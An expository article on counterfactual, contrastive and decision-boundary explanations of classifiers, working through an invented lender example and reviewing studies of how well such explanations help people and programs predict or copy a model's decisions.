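# Counterfactual and contrastive explanations as aids to predicting what a classifier will do

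## The explanations and the prediction tests

Counterfactual and contrastive explanations are two ways to account for a single output of a machine-learning model. They are studied in explainable AI, a field that exists largely because many models compute their outputs from millions of numbers that nobody can usefully read. One hope is that explanations will help people predict what a model will do. For example, someone who understands why a model turned down one loan application should be better able to predict its decision on the next. Experiments can test whether explanations really help in this way, but researchers do not always use the key terms in these experiments in the same sense.

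The models are mostly classifiers, which assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as approve or reject. The input consists of features, such as an applicant's income, the words of a review or the pixels of a photograph. Many classifiers compute a numerical score and compare it with a threshold. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the output switches from one class to another.

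An invented lender will serve as the running example. It approves an applicant when

2 × income − 3 × debt ≥ 60,

with both figures in thousands. One applicant has an income of 45 and a debt of 20, which gives a score of 90 − 60 = 30, and the lender rejects her. On a chart with income along one axis and debt along the other, the decision boundary is the straight line where the score is exactly 60. The applicant can reach that line by raising her income to 60 or by cutting her debt to 10. She can also do some of each: an income of 51 with a debt of 14 scores 60 too. A real classifier may have hundreds of features and a boundary that bends, and its formula would mean little to an applicant even if the lender printed it.

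### What people see

A feature-importance explanation is a list of scores showing how much each feature pushed the prediction one way or the other. Two methods for producing these scores, LIME and SHAP, appear throughout the experiments. LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), makes many altered copies of the input, records the classifier's output for each, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies close to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the scores. SHAP, introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), uses an idea from cooperative game theory. It averages the effect of learning a feature's value over every order in which the features could be learned.

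For a linear score like the lender's, with features that vary independently, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its value and the average. Suppose the average applicant has an income of 55 and a debt of 12, which gives a score of 74. The rejected applicant's income then gets 2 × (45 − 55) = −20, and her debt gets −3 × (20 − 12) = −24. Together they account for the whole drop from 74 to her score of 30.

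Those two numbers do not show what would get the applicant the loan. If the lender kept its formula but lowered its threshold from 60 to 50, her scores would still be −20 and −24, although an income of 55 would now be enough. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) makes the same point about a refused credit application in which income and loan amount have the largest weights. It points out that the weights do not show whether changing income or loan amount alone would be enough, whether both would have to change, or whether even changing both would fail.

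A counterfactual explanation fills that particular gap. It is a changed version of the input, as close to the original as possible, that the classifier puts in a different class. For the rejected applicant it might read: with an income of 60, she would have got the loan. The idea became prominent through Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, whose main concern was what European data protection law could offer people affected by automated decisions. They wanted an explanation that a layperson could act on or contest without understanding the model's internal logic. To find one, they search for the x′ that solves

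min over x′, max over λ: λ (f_w(x′) − y′)² + d(x_i, x′).

Here x_i is the original input, x′ is the changed version, f_w is the model with trained weights w, and y′ is the desired output. The squared term measures how far the model's output for x′ is from y′, and the distance function d measures how far x′ is from x_i. The parameter λ sets how much the squared term counts relative to the distance. Unlike training, which adjusts the weights to fit fixed data, this search keeps the weights fixed and changes the input. In practice, Wachter and colleagues repeatedly solve for x′, increasing λ each time, until the output is close enough to y′.

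With the lender, x_i is the pair (45, 20) and y′ is 60. Let d be the sum of the sizes of the changes, in thousands. At λ = 0.01, missing the target score carries little penalty, and the best compromise cuts the debt only to about 15.6, for a score of 43. At λ = 1, the debt comes down to 10.06 and the score reaches 59.8. Larger values of λ bring the debt still closer to 10, which lies on the boundary. For a complicated model, the search can get stuck at a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall, so Wachter and colleagues start it from several random points and keep the best result. The other results can serve as alternative counterfactuals for the same person.

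A contrastive explanation says why the model gave one output rather than a named alternative. The standard account is Miller (2017), *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, which surveys research on explanation in philosophy and psychology. Miller argues that when people ask why an event P happened, they mean "Why P rather than Q?", even if they leave Q unspoken. Following the philosopher Peter Lipton, Miller calls P the fact and Q the foil. Whether an answer is good depends on the foil. If somebody asks why Elizabeth opened the door, "because she was hot" is a good answer when the foil is leaving the door shut, but useless when the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain either action.

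Miller distinguishes the foil, an outcome that did not occur (here the approval), from the counterfactual, a hypothetical situation in which the cause was absent (here an income other than 45). With only two classes, the foil is always the other class, and the two kinds of explanation are nearly the same: the lender rejected the applicant rather than approving her because, at a debt of 20, approval requires an income of 60 and she has 45. With a third class they can differ, because the answer depends on the foil. Suppose the lender referred applicants who score between 40 and 60 to a human loan officer. "Why rejected rather than referred?" would then have one answer (an income of 50 would have been enough), and "why rejected rather than approved?" would have another.

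Contrastive explanations are appealing partly because they are shorter than complete ones. Mentioning six legs is enough to explain why an image shows a beetle rather than a spider, whereas a complete explanation would have to list every condition for being a beetle. However, Miller reports that the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber think some why-questions have no foil and are asked out of curiosity about how a fact came about. A practical difficulty is that software often has to guess a foil that the person never stated.

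The word "contrastive" has a second meaning in the technical literature. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) uses it for minimal sets of features that must change to get a different decision. In that sense the applicant has two contrastive explanations, {income} and {debt}, and neither includes a figure for the change. Below, a contrastive explanation always means one with a fact and a foil.

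The last kind, the decision-boundary explanation, is a sequence of edits that turns an input into a counterfactual with the opposite prediction, showing the model's score at each step. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, build this explanation by sampling variations of the input until some cross the boundary. From those they choose the one with the fewest edited features, breaking ties by closeness to the input in the model's internal representation. They then order the edits by choosing, at each step, the remaining edit that changes the score least.

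The lender's applicant needs only one edit, so her path would normally have a single step, from 30 to 60. But suppose the sampling had found only an applicant with an income of 55 and a debt of 14. Cutting the debt adds 18 to the score and raising the income adds 20. The smaller change comes first, so the path goes from 30 to 48 to 68. Somebody who sees this path learns that cutting the debt alone was not enough.

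### How small is the smallest change?

The definition of a counterfactual explanation includes the phrase "as close as possible", so it needs a measure of closeness. The applicant could raise her income by 15 thousand or cut her debt by 10 thousand. The debt cut is the smaller amount, but it may be the larger change relative to the usual differences between applicants, if most of their debts lie within a few thousand of each other and their incomes often differ by 15 thousand.

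Wachter and colleagues therefore suggest, as a starting point to be refined for each task, dividing the absolute change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation and adding up the results. The median absolute deviation is the median of the gaps between each person's value and the median value. A feature that varies a lot across the population can then change a lot while adding little to the total. Adding up absolute changes also tends to produce counterfactuals that alter only a few features, which are easier to communicate. The table applies this measure and three others to the applicant, supposing a median absolute deviation of 15 for income and 5 for debt.

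| Measure of distance | Closest approved version of the applicant |
|---|---|
| Sum of changes, in thousands | Income 45, debt 10 |
| Sum of squared changes | Income 49.6, debt 13.1 |
| Sum of changes, each divided by its median absolute deviation | Income 60, debt 20 |
| Number of features changed | A tie between changing income only and changing debt only |

The lender and the applicant are the same in every row. Under the weighted measure, changing income counts as the smaller change whenever income's deviation is more than one and a half times that of debt, so the explanation depends partly on who else has applied. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) points out that real lenders might therefore give different explanations depending on how they scale the attributes. It also notes that researchers had mostly settled on the weighted measure.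 Researchers have since used a wider range of distances. The review *Unifying VXAI* (2025) lists them and finds that the choice significantly affects the results. It also separates proximity, the size of the overall change, from sparsity, the number of features changed. The explanation in the second row of the table makes the smallest overall change, as measured by squared distance, but changes the most features.

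The choice of distance measure can matter much more than in the lender's case. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and admission test score. The network predicted a below-average result for one student, who had a grade average of 2.7 and a test score of 18.3, and they searched for the closest version of the student for whom it would predict an average result. Plain squared distance produced a student with a test score of 20.6 and a grade average of 8.4, which is far outside the range of real grades. The weighted measure left the grade average alone and raised the test score to 34.9. Any experiment that tests counterfactual explanations therefore also tests a measure of distance.

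### What people have to predict

Both standard tests go back to *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017), which argued that researchers should stop relying on their own sense of which models are understandable. It proposed, among other things, giving people simplified tasks that depend on understanding the model. In forward simulation, a person receives an input and an explanation and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is right. An applicant with an income of 70 and a debt of 25 scores 65, so the correct response is "approve", even if she will never repay the loan. Simulation accuracy is the share of a person's predictions that match the model's output.

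The test is often too easy when people predict the model's output on the same input that was explained, because the explanation can reveal the answer. A LIME explanation, for example, may display the model's predicted probability. Hase and Bansal therefore explain one set of inputs and test people on another. Their participants study 16 examples with the model's outputs, predict the outputs for new inputs, return to the same 16 examples with explanations added, and predict again. The change in accuracy between the two rounds is the estimated effect of the explanations. They also balance the test inputs between cases the model gets right and cases it gets wrong, so that participants gain no advantage by guessing the true label.

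Counterfactual simulation starts from an input whose output the person already knows. In the wording of Doshi-Velez and Kim, people receive an explanation, an input and an output, and "are asked what must be changed" to obtain a desired output; the definition also allows for "related variants". For the rejected applicant, any income of 60 or more would be a correct answer, and so would any debt of 10 or less. Hase and Bansal turned the task round. They edit the input themselves and ask the participant what the model will do with the edited version, on the grounds that this scales better than collecting people's own edits. A question in this style would be whether the lender approves the same applicant with an income of 52 and a debt of 16. (It does not, since she scores 56.)

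Most later experiments follow Hase and Bansal. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) sets out the logic for models that answer questions. A predictor sees the original input, the model's answer and a changed input, and predicts the model's new answer. The predictor then repeats the task with an explanation of the original answer added, and any improvement is attributed to the explanation.

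The older version is still in use. Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, asked participants to change one attribute of a wine or a mushroom as little as possible so that a model would classify it differently. Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, had participants rewrite hotel reviews to make a fake-review detector less confident in its classification.

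The two versions measure slightly different things. Arora and colleagues favour editing because it gives credit for partial knowledge. A person may know a few associations that reliably shift a model's output without understanding how all the factors combine. Predicting the effect of somebody else's edit is harder in this respect, because the person cannot choose to edit the features she understands.

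The word "counterfactual" can be confusing here because it describes both a kind of explanation that participants see and a kind of prediction test that they take, called counterfactual simulation. Either can be used without the other. A participant can study SHAP scores and then take a counterfactual simulation test, or study counterfactual explanations and then predict the outputs for entirely new applicants. Hase and Bansal used both tests to evaluate every explanation method in their study.

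Prediction tests of counterfactual explanations need some care in their design, because participants may be able to copy the answer from the explanation. If participants can choose any edit that changes the classifier's decision, the explanation already gives them a correct one. A participant who has read that an income of 60 would have got the applicant her loan can repeat that figure and score full marks without having learned anything else about the lender. If the experimenter chooses the edits, copying works only when an edit happens to match the explanation. For an applicant with an income of 52 and a debt of 16, the participant has to work out from one flipped case what the lender would do.

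## What one flipped case reveals about other inputs

The usual argument for showing people counterfactual explanations has three steps. The changed input, or flipped case, lies just across the decision boundary. People who see it therefore learn what the decision depended on. The classifier applies the same rule to every input, so they can then predict outputs they have not seen. The lender's rule is simple enough that we can check each step.

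A flipped case lies just across the boundary only if the search has found the closest one. With an income of 60 and a debt of 20, the applicant scores exactly 60, so her flipped case does lie there. Practical methods often overshoot. In *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations*, Dissanayake and Dutta (2024) compared several of them on credit data, using neural networks that approved an applicant at a score of 0.5 or more. Apart from a search for the closest flipped case in straight-line distance, the methods often produced flipped cases that scored far above 0.5. If the lender's software suggested an income of 75, the applicant would get the loan at that income, but she could easily conclude, wrongly, that 65 was too little.

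The flipped case, an applicant with an income of 60 and a debt of 20, shows that income matters to the lender, at least for somebody with a debt of 20. It shows nothing about the effect of debt, because a lender that ignored debt and approved everybody with an income of 60 or more could give the same explanation. That lender would approve an applicant with an income of 60 and a debt of 40, whom the real lender would reject with a score of 0.

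From the explanation alone, a reader learns only that the lender rejects (45, 20) and approves (60, 20). Any conclusion about other inputs depends on an assumption about how the lender works.

### What the reader has to assume

The most natural assumption is that more income and less debt never hurt an applicant. The flipped case then implies that anyone with an income of 60 or more and a debt of 20 or less gets the loan, and the original case implies that anyone with an income of 45 or less and a debt of 20 or more is rejected. A reader who also knows that 60 is the lowest income that would have gotten the original applicant the loan can predict rejection for every income below 60 when the debt is 20 or more. The assumption can be wrong, since a real lender might reject people with no debt because they have no record of repaying any.

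Even when the assumption about direction is right, it leaves many cases undecided. Two new applicants at (50, 12) and (50, 18) score 64 and 46, so the lender approves the first and rejects the second. The assumption doesn't predict either decision, because both applicants have more income and less debt than the original applicant but less income than the flipped case.

A second flipped case, (45, 10), does not help, because both applicants have more income but also more debt. Many lenders are consistent with everything the reader has seen. One that approves anybody with an income of at least 60 or a debt of at most 10 would reject both new applicants. Another that also approves anybody with an income of at least 50 and a debt of at most 18 would accept both. Neither lender penalises extra income or lower debt.

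The two flipped cases do settle everything if the reader assumes that the boundary is straight and that both cases lie on it. The line through (60, 20) and (45, 10) is

income = 30 + 1.5 × debt,

which is the lender's rule in another form. At a debt of 12 an applicant needs an income of 48, and at a debt of 18 she needs 57.

A person can apply this without finding the boundary line. Starting from (45, 20), the applicant needs either 15 more income or 10 less debt to flip the output. When the boundary is straight, partial changes add up, and the output flips once the fractions of the required changes sum to 1. For the applicant at (50, 12), the fractions are 5/15 of the income change and 8/10 of the debt change. They sum to 1.13, so the output flips. For the applicant at (50, 18), they are 5/15 and 2/10, which sum to 0.53, so it doesn't. A person could do this in her head, but only if she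 had both flipped cases and thought to add the fractions.

The two assumptions in that calculation do different jobs. Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries*, worked out which new inputs a set of labelled cases settles when the boundary is straight but the cases need not lie on it. A new input x must get a "yes" if

x = Σ uᵢ xᵢ − Σ vⱼ xⱼ, with Σ uᵢ − Σ vⱼ = 1,

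where the xᵢ are the approved cases, the xⱼ are the rejected cases, and no weight is negative. The applicant at (50, 12) passes this test, with weights of 1/3 on (60, 20), 4/5 on (45, 10) and 2/15 on the rejected (45, 20).

On the chart, a line from the rejected applicant to (50, 12) crosses the segment between the two flipped cases at about (49.4, 12.9). Both ends of that segment get a "yes", so with a straight boundary every point on it does. The output can change only once along a line, and it has already changed to "yes" at the crossing, so it is still "yes" at (50, 12). The applicant at (50, 18) lies short of the segment, so the labels alone don't determine her output. The reader can work it out only by knowing that the flipped cases lie exactly on the boundary.

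If a counterfactual is the closest case that flips the decision, every case closer to the original must get the original decision. Under the weighted measure described earlier, where a change of 15 in income counts as much as a change of 5 in debt, (60, 20) lies at a distance of 1 from the original. The applicant at (50, 18) lies at a distance of 0.73, so the lender must reject her, whatever the shape of the boundary. The applicant at (50, 12) lies at 1.93, so the lender might accept or reject her. Few people who receive an explanation know which distance measure produced it, so most cannot make this inference.

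### More features and bent boundaries

A straight boundary in d features is defined by d weights and a threshold, but multiplying them all by the same positive number changes nothing, so only d numbers are unknown. Each flipped case that lies exactly on the boundary removes one unknown, so a reader needs d of them, none redundant. The original input then shows which side is which. For a model with 23 features, the reader needs 23 flipped cases and has to add 23 fractions.

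Otto and colleagues show that the number of explanations needed can be much smaller if the search uses ordinary straight-line distance. The shortest route to a straight boundary meets it at a right angle, so the sizes of the changes are proportional to the weights. For the lender, the closest flipped case on this measure is (49.6, 13.1). Income rises by 4.6 and debt falls by 6.9, a ratio of 2 to 3, and the lender's weights are 2 and −3. A reader who knows the geometry can therefore recover the whole rule from one explanation.

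If the size of a change is measured by, for example, the sum of absolute changes, one flipped case is not enough to recover the classifier's boundary. Flipped cases chosen this way tend to differ from the original in only one or two features, so they leave most of the boundary unknown. Otto and colleagues prove that someone who can choose the inputs needs up to one more query than there are features to recover it.

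Real boundaries often bend. Dissanayake and Dutta prove that the right angle survives on any smooth boundary, so each closest flipped case still gives a flat approximation to the boundary near that case. They then calculate how fast a copy of the classifier improves as these flat pieces accumulate, for smooth boundaries that bulge outwards around the approved inputs. The expected share of wrong predictions shrinks roughly in proportion to

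n^(−2/(d−1)),

where n is the number of flipped cases and d is the number of features. With two features, halving the errors takes about 1.4 times as many flipped cases. With five features it takes 4 times as many, and with 21 features about 1,000 times. In simulations with spherical boundaries the error fell faster than the formula predicts.

Decision trees are harder in a different way. A tree tests one feature at a time, such as whether income is above 50, so its boundary is made of steps. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) gives the example of a tree that divides two features into a chessboard. Mapping it takes at least one query in each square, and in the worst case the number of queries grows with the product of the numbers of splits on each feature. In this example, a flipped case in one square reveals nothing about a distant square, and a reader who assumed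 that increasing a feature never makes the outcome worse would often be wrong.

### What feature weights settle instead

The SHAP values for the rejected applicant were −20 for income and −24 for debt. A reader who knows the average applicant, at (55, 12), can divide each value by the applicant's difference from the average to recover the weights, 2 and −3. She then knows the direction of each feature's effect and that an extra thousand of debt cancels 1.5 thousand of income. She can rank any two applicants, and she knows that the lender rejects everyone who ranks below this applicant.

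Our two new applicants both rank above the rejected one, but we can't predict either outcome from the weights alone, because the threshold could be anywhere above 30. One flipped case shows that the threshold is 2 × 60 − 3 × 20 = 60. With a straight boundary, then, the weights give the reader every number needed except the threshold, which a flipped case provides. That suggests showing people both the weights and a flipped case, provided that they can do the arithmetic.

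Fernández-Loría and colleagues show that weights can also mislead about a single decision, because a feature with a large weight for a score may not affect the decision. An applicant at (100, 20) has the same SHAP value for debt, −24, as the rejected applicant, but the lender would approve her with or without that debt.

Programs that copy models can use weights very efficiently. *Cutpurse* (2026) credits earlier work with showing that a linear model can be reconstructed exactly from its gradients, which list how fast the output changes with each feature. For a model with a nonlinear boundary, the weights describe only its behaviour near the input.

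### What programs learn from flipped cases

Several researchers have measured how much information flipped cases carry by giving them to a program. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, did this to evaluate DiCE, their method for producing several varied flipped cases for one input. To estimate how well a user could guess where the boundary ran nearby, they used a very simple program in place of the user. For each new input, the program finds the most similar case among the original and the flipped cases, and predicts the same output.

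Mothilal and colleagues gave a program the original input and at most ten flipped cases, then tested its predictions on 1,000 random inputs at each of three distances from the original. They compared it with the linear model that LIME fits to 5,000 samples. Their main measure was the F1 score for the flipped class, which combines the share of predicted flips that are real with the share of real flips that are predicted. On income data, with four flipped cases and the closest test inputs, the program scored 0.44 and LIME scored 0.19.

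The program beat LIME in most of the other comparisons too. On a set of loan data, however, with ten flipped cases, it missed many real flips close to the original and fell behind. The program's score rose quickly with the first few flipped cases, and two seemed enough for a reasonable idea of the boundary.

The lender example shows why a second flipped case helps this program so much, and also where the program goes wrong. Given only (45, 20) and (60, 20), the program wrongly rejects the applicant at (50, 12). Adding (45, 10) corrects this, and the program also gets (50, 18) right. However, among applicants with a debt of 20, it switches from "reject" to "approve" at an income of 52.5, halfway between the original and the flipped case, although the lender rejects everybody below 60. The program treats the flipped case as an ordinary approved applicant and ignores that it marks the edge.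 Mothilal and colleagues describe the program as a best case for a rational user, but somebody who understood what "closest" means could do better, and somebody who misread the explanation could do worse. They left testing with people to future work.

Security researchers study how easily an outsider can copy a model by sending it inputs and collecting its answers, which they call model extraction. They measure the copy's fidelity, the share of test inputs on which it agrees with the original. This is in effect the copy's simulation accuracy. In *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020) trained neural networks on the outputs and flipped cases they collected from a target model. The table compares these copies with copies trained on labels alone, when the copier knew the target's design.

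| Data the target model was trained on | Fidelity after 100 queries with flipped cases | Fidelity after 1,000 queries with flipped cases | Fidelity from labels alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomes of US adults | 89% | 94% | 81% (8,059 labels) |
| Reoffending in Florida | 87% | 93% | 71% (1,192 labels) |
| Credit card defaults in Taiwan | 97% | 99% | 89% (4,948 labels) |

The advantage is large, though it depends on the comparison and on which inputs the copier sends. On the reoffending data, copying from labels alone reached 85% when the copier tried several network designs and kept the best. When Aïvodji and colleagues sent 1,000 random queries to the income model, with no knowledge of the real population, fidelity was about 84% to 86%.

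These copies share the nearest-case program's weakness. Dissanayake and Dutta found that a copy trained on flipped cases as if they were ordinary approved inputs puts its boundary too far towards the rejected side, especially when the system explains only rejections, as a lender probably would. They instead give the flipped cases a target score of 0.5, the value at the boundary, and don't penalise the copy for scoring them higher. With 400 queries on four datasets, this raised fidelity on realistic test inputs from 89–92% to 94–99%. The improvement comes from using the fact that a flipped case lies near the boundary, which a person would also have to know.

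The type of flipped case also matters. On one credit dataset, with 200 queries, copies trained on the closest flipped cases reached 96%, while those trained on cases from a method designed to make them look realistic reached 82%. But Khouna and colleagues found that programs that treat flipped cases as ordinary examples made more faithful copies from DiCE's looser flipped cases than from the closest ones, and they attributed this to greater variety. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks that use explanations, also reports that several varied counterfactuals per input help a copier more than one does.

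A newer algorithm by Khouna and colleagues copies a decision tree exactly. It finds the flipped case closest to the centre of a region, splits the region at the value that changed, and repeats this in each part until no flipped case remains. It usually needs far fewer queries than an older exact method.

These results show that flipped cases carry a lot of information about the boundary. But the copying programs had hundreds of flipped cases and could often choose their own inputs, while a participant in an experiment sees only a few that someone else chose and has to remember them.

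Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, propose matching real experiments more closely by training a program on exactly the information participants would receive and testing it on the questions they would answer. When two types of explanation led to clearly different accuracy in the program, the researchers found a similar gap among people. They warn against using the program's accuracy to forecast human accuracy, so the method is best suited to ruling out explanations that contain too little information to help anybody.

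### What a fair test has to ask

The lender example suggests sorting test questions by what a participant needs in order to answer them. Suppose she has seen the lender reject (45, 20) and has read that it would have approved (60, 20).

| New applicant | Lender's output | What the participant needs |
|---|---|---|
| (60, 20) | Approve | Only the explanation, which contains the answer |
| (65, 15) | Approve | The assumption that more income and less debt never hurt |
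| (40, 25) | Reject | The same assumption |
| (50, 12) | Approve | Some idea of where the boundary runs |
| (50, 18) | Reject | Some idea of where the boundary runs |

A participant who knows nothing about the boundary can answer the top three questions correctly and guess the other two, scoring 80% on average. Overall accuracy alone doesn't distinguish her from someone who has partly learned the boundary, so experiments should report accuracy separately for each type of question.

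Hase and Bansal test people on inputs that nobody has explained to them. This removes questions like the one about (60, 20), but not those that need only the direction. For these, experimenters need a control group that sees no explanations, because most people already know that lenders like high incomes, and experimenters should not credit the explanation for that knowledge. Some published tests ask only about direction, such as Chen and colleagues' task of saying whether a model's output rises when a particular feature rises. They drew the questions from many different models so that a program could not memorise how one of them behaved.

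Questions about the boundary work best in pairs such as (50, 12) and (50, 18). Both applicants are better off than the rejected one, but the lender approves only the first, so a participant who predicts approval after any improvement gets one right and one wrong. If the test included only the first applicant, that participant would seem to understand how the lender decides.

The form of the question also affects how well people do. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested this in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, using invented systems that recommended meals or medicines to aliens so that participants could not rely on what they already knew. The explanation was a set of rules, for example that a calm alien wants dairy or vegetables. In forward simulation, participants received three observations about an alien and chose something the system would recommend. In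 the counterfactual task, they saw a recommendation and a change to one observation, and said whether the change would affect the alien's satisfaction. In the verification task, they checked a given recommendation against the rules.

Lage and colleagues ran six experiments, each with 150 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. They kept only the 367 of 900 participants who passed a set of practice questions and spent no more than five minutes on any question. The figures below compare counterfactual questions with forward simulation across the six experiments.

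| Measure | Counterfactual questions compared with forward simulation |
|---|---|
| Time taken to reach a correct answer | 9 to 21 seconds longer |
| Odds of a correct answer | 0.18 to 0.69 times as high |
| Difficulty rating on a five-point scale | 0.3 to 1.0 points harder |

The difference in time was statistically significant in five of the six experiments after correction for multiple tests. The lower accuracy is striking because the counterfactual question had only two possible answers, so guessing would be right half the time. Participants could also consult the complete rules while they answered, so the extra difficulty must have come from the reasoning and not from missing information. The counterfactual question always came last in each group of three, so tiredness could have played a small part.

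Lage and colleagues think participants first worked out the answer for the original observations and then did the extra reasoning. If so, the gap may be smaller in tests like Hase and Bansal's, which tell participants the output for the original input. But Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, cite another study in which people were less accurate at producing a change that would alter an output than at predicting an output. Warren and colleagues link this to psychological evidence that counterfactual thinking takes effort because people have to hold more than one possibility in mind.

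A low score on counterfactual simulation is weak evidence against an explanation if it is compared only with a forward simulation score. It should be compared with the scores of people who answer the same counterfactual questions without the explanation.

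## Edit paths that cross the decision boundary

A flipped case shows the reader the original input and a changed version on the other side of the decision boundary, but not how the model's score moved between them. A decision-boundary explanation shows part of that change by listing the edits one at a time, with the score after each. Hase and Bansal tested whether such edit paths help people predict what a classifier will do, in an experiment that also covered LIME and three other kinds of explanation.

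### From pictures to words and tables

The idea came from work on images. *xGEMs* (Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues, 2018) uses a generative model, a network that turns short lists of numbers into realistic images. The method converts a photograph into such a list, called its latent representation, and adjusts the numbers a little at a time until the classifier's label switches. The search penalises both distance from the original and failure to reach the desired label, much as Wachter and colleagues' search does. Turning the numbers back into an image at each step gives a row of pictures, each with the classifier's confidence.

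The intermediate images on a path can reveal classifier behavior that the two endpoints don't show. One path for handwritten digits runs from a 5 to a 7, but the classifier labels some of the images in between as 8, although they look like 7s to people. Joshi and colleagues also trained two classifiers to tell black hair from blond, the first on a mixed set of faces and the second on a set in which everyone with black hair was male and everyone with blond hair was female. The path across the decision boundary also changed the person's apparent gender for 17% of faces with the first classifier and 43% with the second.

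In *ExplainGAN*, Samangouei, Saeedi and colleagues (2018) trained a network to alter an image so that it crosses the decision boundary, with changes large enough to see. The smallest change that flips the label is usually too slight for people to notice, so it explains little. The researchers did not ask people to predict a classifier's output.

Hase and Bansal knew of no such method for classifiers of text or tables, so they wrote the simple search described earlier. It samples 10,000 variations of each input, picks one that flips the prediction with few edits, and orders those edits from smallest to largest effect on the score. At each step, participants see the evidence margin, which is the positive class's score minus the negative class's. If a path has more than four steps, they see only the last four.

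To pick the flipped variation, the search uses a single distance,

d(x₁, x₂) = (number of features that differ) + ‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖²,

where f gives the latent representation. The squared term is small enough that it only breaks ties.

The prediction should normally flip at the last step. If an earlier version on the path had already flipped, the search would have chosen it for needing fewer edits, provided the sample included it. The biggest jumps in the margin also tend to come late, because the path puts the small ones first. Cutting a long path to four steps therefore usually drops the edits that mattered least.

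The lender's margin is the score minus 60, so the rejected applicant starts at −30. On her two-step path to an income of 55 and a debt of 14, the margin rises by 3 for each thousand of debt she cuts and by 2 for each thousand of income she adds. A reader who assumes that these rates hold everywhere can now predict the decisions for the two applicants that a single flipped case left undetermined. The applicant with an income of 50 and a debt of 12 has a margin of −30 + 10 + 24 = +4, so the lender approves her. The applicant with an income of 50 and a debt of 18 has a margin of −30 + 10 + 6 = −14, so the lender rejects her. A reader can therefore work out a linear classifier's whole rule from a path that edits every feature, including the threshold that SHAP values leave out.

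Much of this advantage disappears with a neural network that reads sentences. The effect of one edit can depend on the edits before it, and the path shows only one order, whereas SHAP averages over all orders. Words also aren't quantities, so an edit doesn't reveal a rate per thousand that the reader can apply to other edits. Someone who learns how far the margin moves when "unique" replaces "rich" still doesn't know how far it would move if "vibrant" did.

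### The experiment

Hase and Bansal used two neural networks. One labelled excerpts from movie reviews as positive or negative and was right on 81% of test reviews. The other used US census records from the standard Adult dataset to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and was right on 83%.

Hase and Bansal recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, paid them $15 an hour, trained them in the task and tested them in person. Two failed a screening test and one finished suspiciously fast, so they kept data from 29. Ten of these took a second test with a different dataset and a different kind of explanation. The 39 tests produced 2,166 predictions, 1,103 in forward simulation and 1,063 in counterfactual simulation.

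Each test paired one dataset with one of five explanations: LIME, Anchor, the decision-boundary path, a prototype or a composite. Anchor gives a short rule listing words or values that make the same prediction very likely whenever they are all present. The prototype explanation came from a separate neural network, which classifies an input by its similarity to stored training examples and displays the most similar one, so participants in that condition were predicting the output of a different classifier. The composite combined the other four but kept only the last step of the decision-boundary path, which is the set of changes that flips the prediction. This step is an ordinary counterfactual explanation, without the scores along the way.

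In both tests, participants made one round of predictions before seeing explanations and one after. In the forward test, they predicted the model's outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs and could not look back at the 16 examples they had studied. In the counterfactual test, they saw each edited input with the original, its true label and the model's prediction for it. The second round added an explanation of that prediction. Half of the edits changed the model's output, so always answering "no change" would score 50%.

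Everyone working with a dataset saw the same items in both rounds, so item difficulty didn't differ between conditions. However, no group went through both rounds without explanations. Participants read the 16 examples twice and answered every question twice, so practice could have raised the second score and tiredness could have lowered it, but Hase and Bansal attribute the whole change to the explanations. They did check whether the gains came from unluckily low first scores, which tend to improve anyway. The largest gains came from conditions that started above the average or within 1.15 percentage points of it, so bad luck at the start doesn't explain them.

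### What the intervals allow

The table gives the change in simulation accuracy from the first round to the second, in percentage points, with the half-width of the 95% interval. The two middle columns group the predictions by dataset, and the last two group the same predictions by test.

| | Movie reviews | Income records | Forward simulation | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy before explanations | 62.67% | 70.74% | 69.71% | 63.13% |
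| Decision boundary | −1.93 ± 13.25 | +5.27 ± 10.08 | −0.92 ± 11.87 | +2.48 ± 11.62 |
| LIME | +0.99 ± 9.58 | +11.25 ± 8.83 | +5.70 ± 9.05 | +5.25 ± 10.59 |
| Anchor | +1.71 ± 9.43 | +5.01 ± 8.58 | +0.86 ± 10.48 | +5.66 ± 7.91 |
| Prototype | +3.68 ± 9.67 | +1.68 ± 10.07 | −2.64 ± 9.59 | +9.53 ± 8.55 |
| Composite | +3.80 ± 11.09 | +0.33 ± 10.30 | −2.07 ± 8.51 | +7.36 ± 9.38 |

Of the twenty changes, only LIME on income records (p = .014) and the prototype explanation in counterfactual simulation (p = .032) are statistically significant. The four p-values for the decision-boundary path range from .271 to .876. Its interval runs from a loss of about 5 points to a gain of about 15 on income records, and from a loss of 15 to a gain of 11 on movie reviews.

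The intervals are this wide mainly because so few people took part. The 39 tests were spread over ten pairings, or about four per pairing. Hase and Bansal computed the intervals with a bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws both the participants and the questions at random from those in the experiment and records how much the result changes. When one of four participants is unusually good or bad, the result changes a lot. The 412 predictions in the decision-boundary condition also came from few tests, since a full test contained up to 64 predictions.

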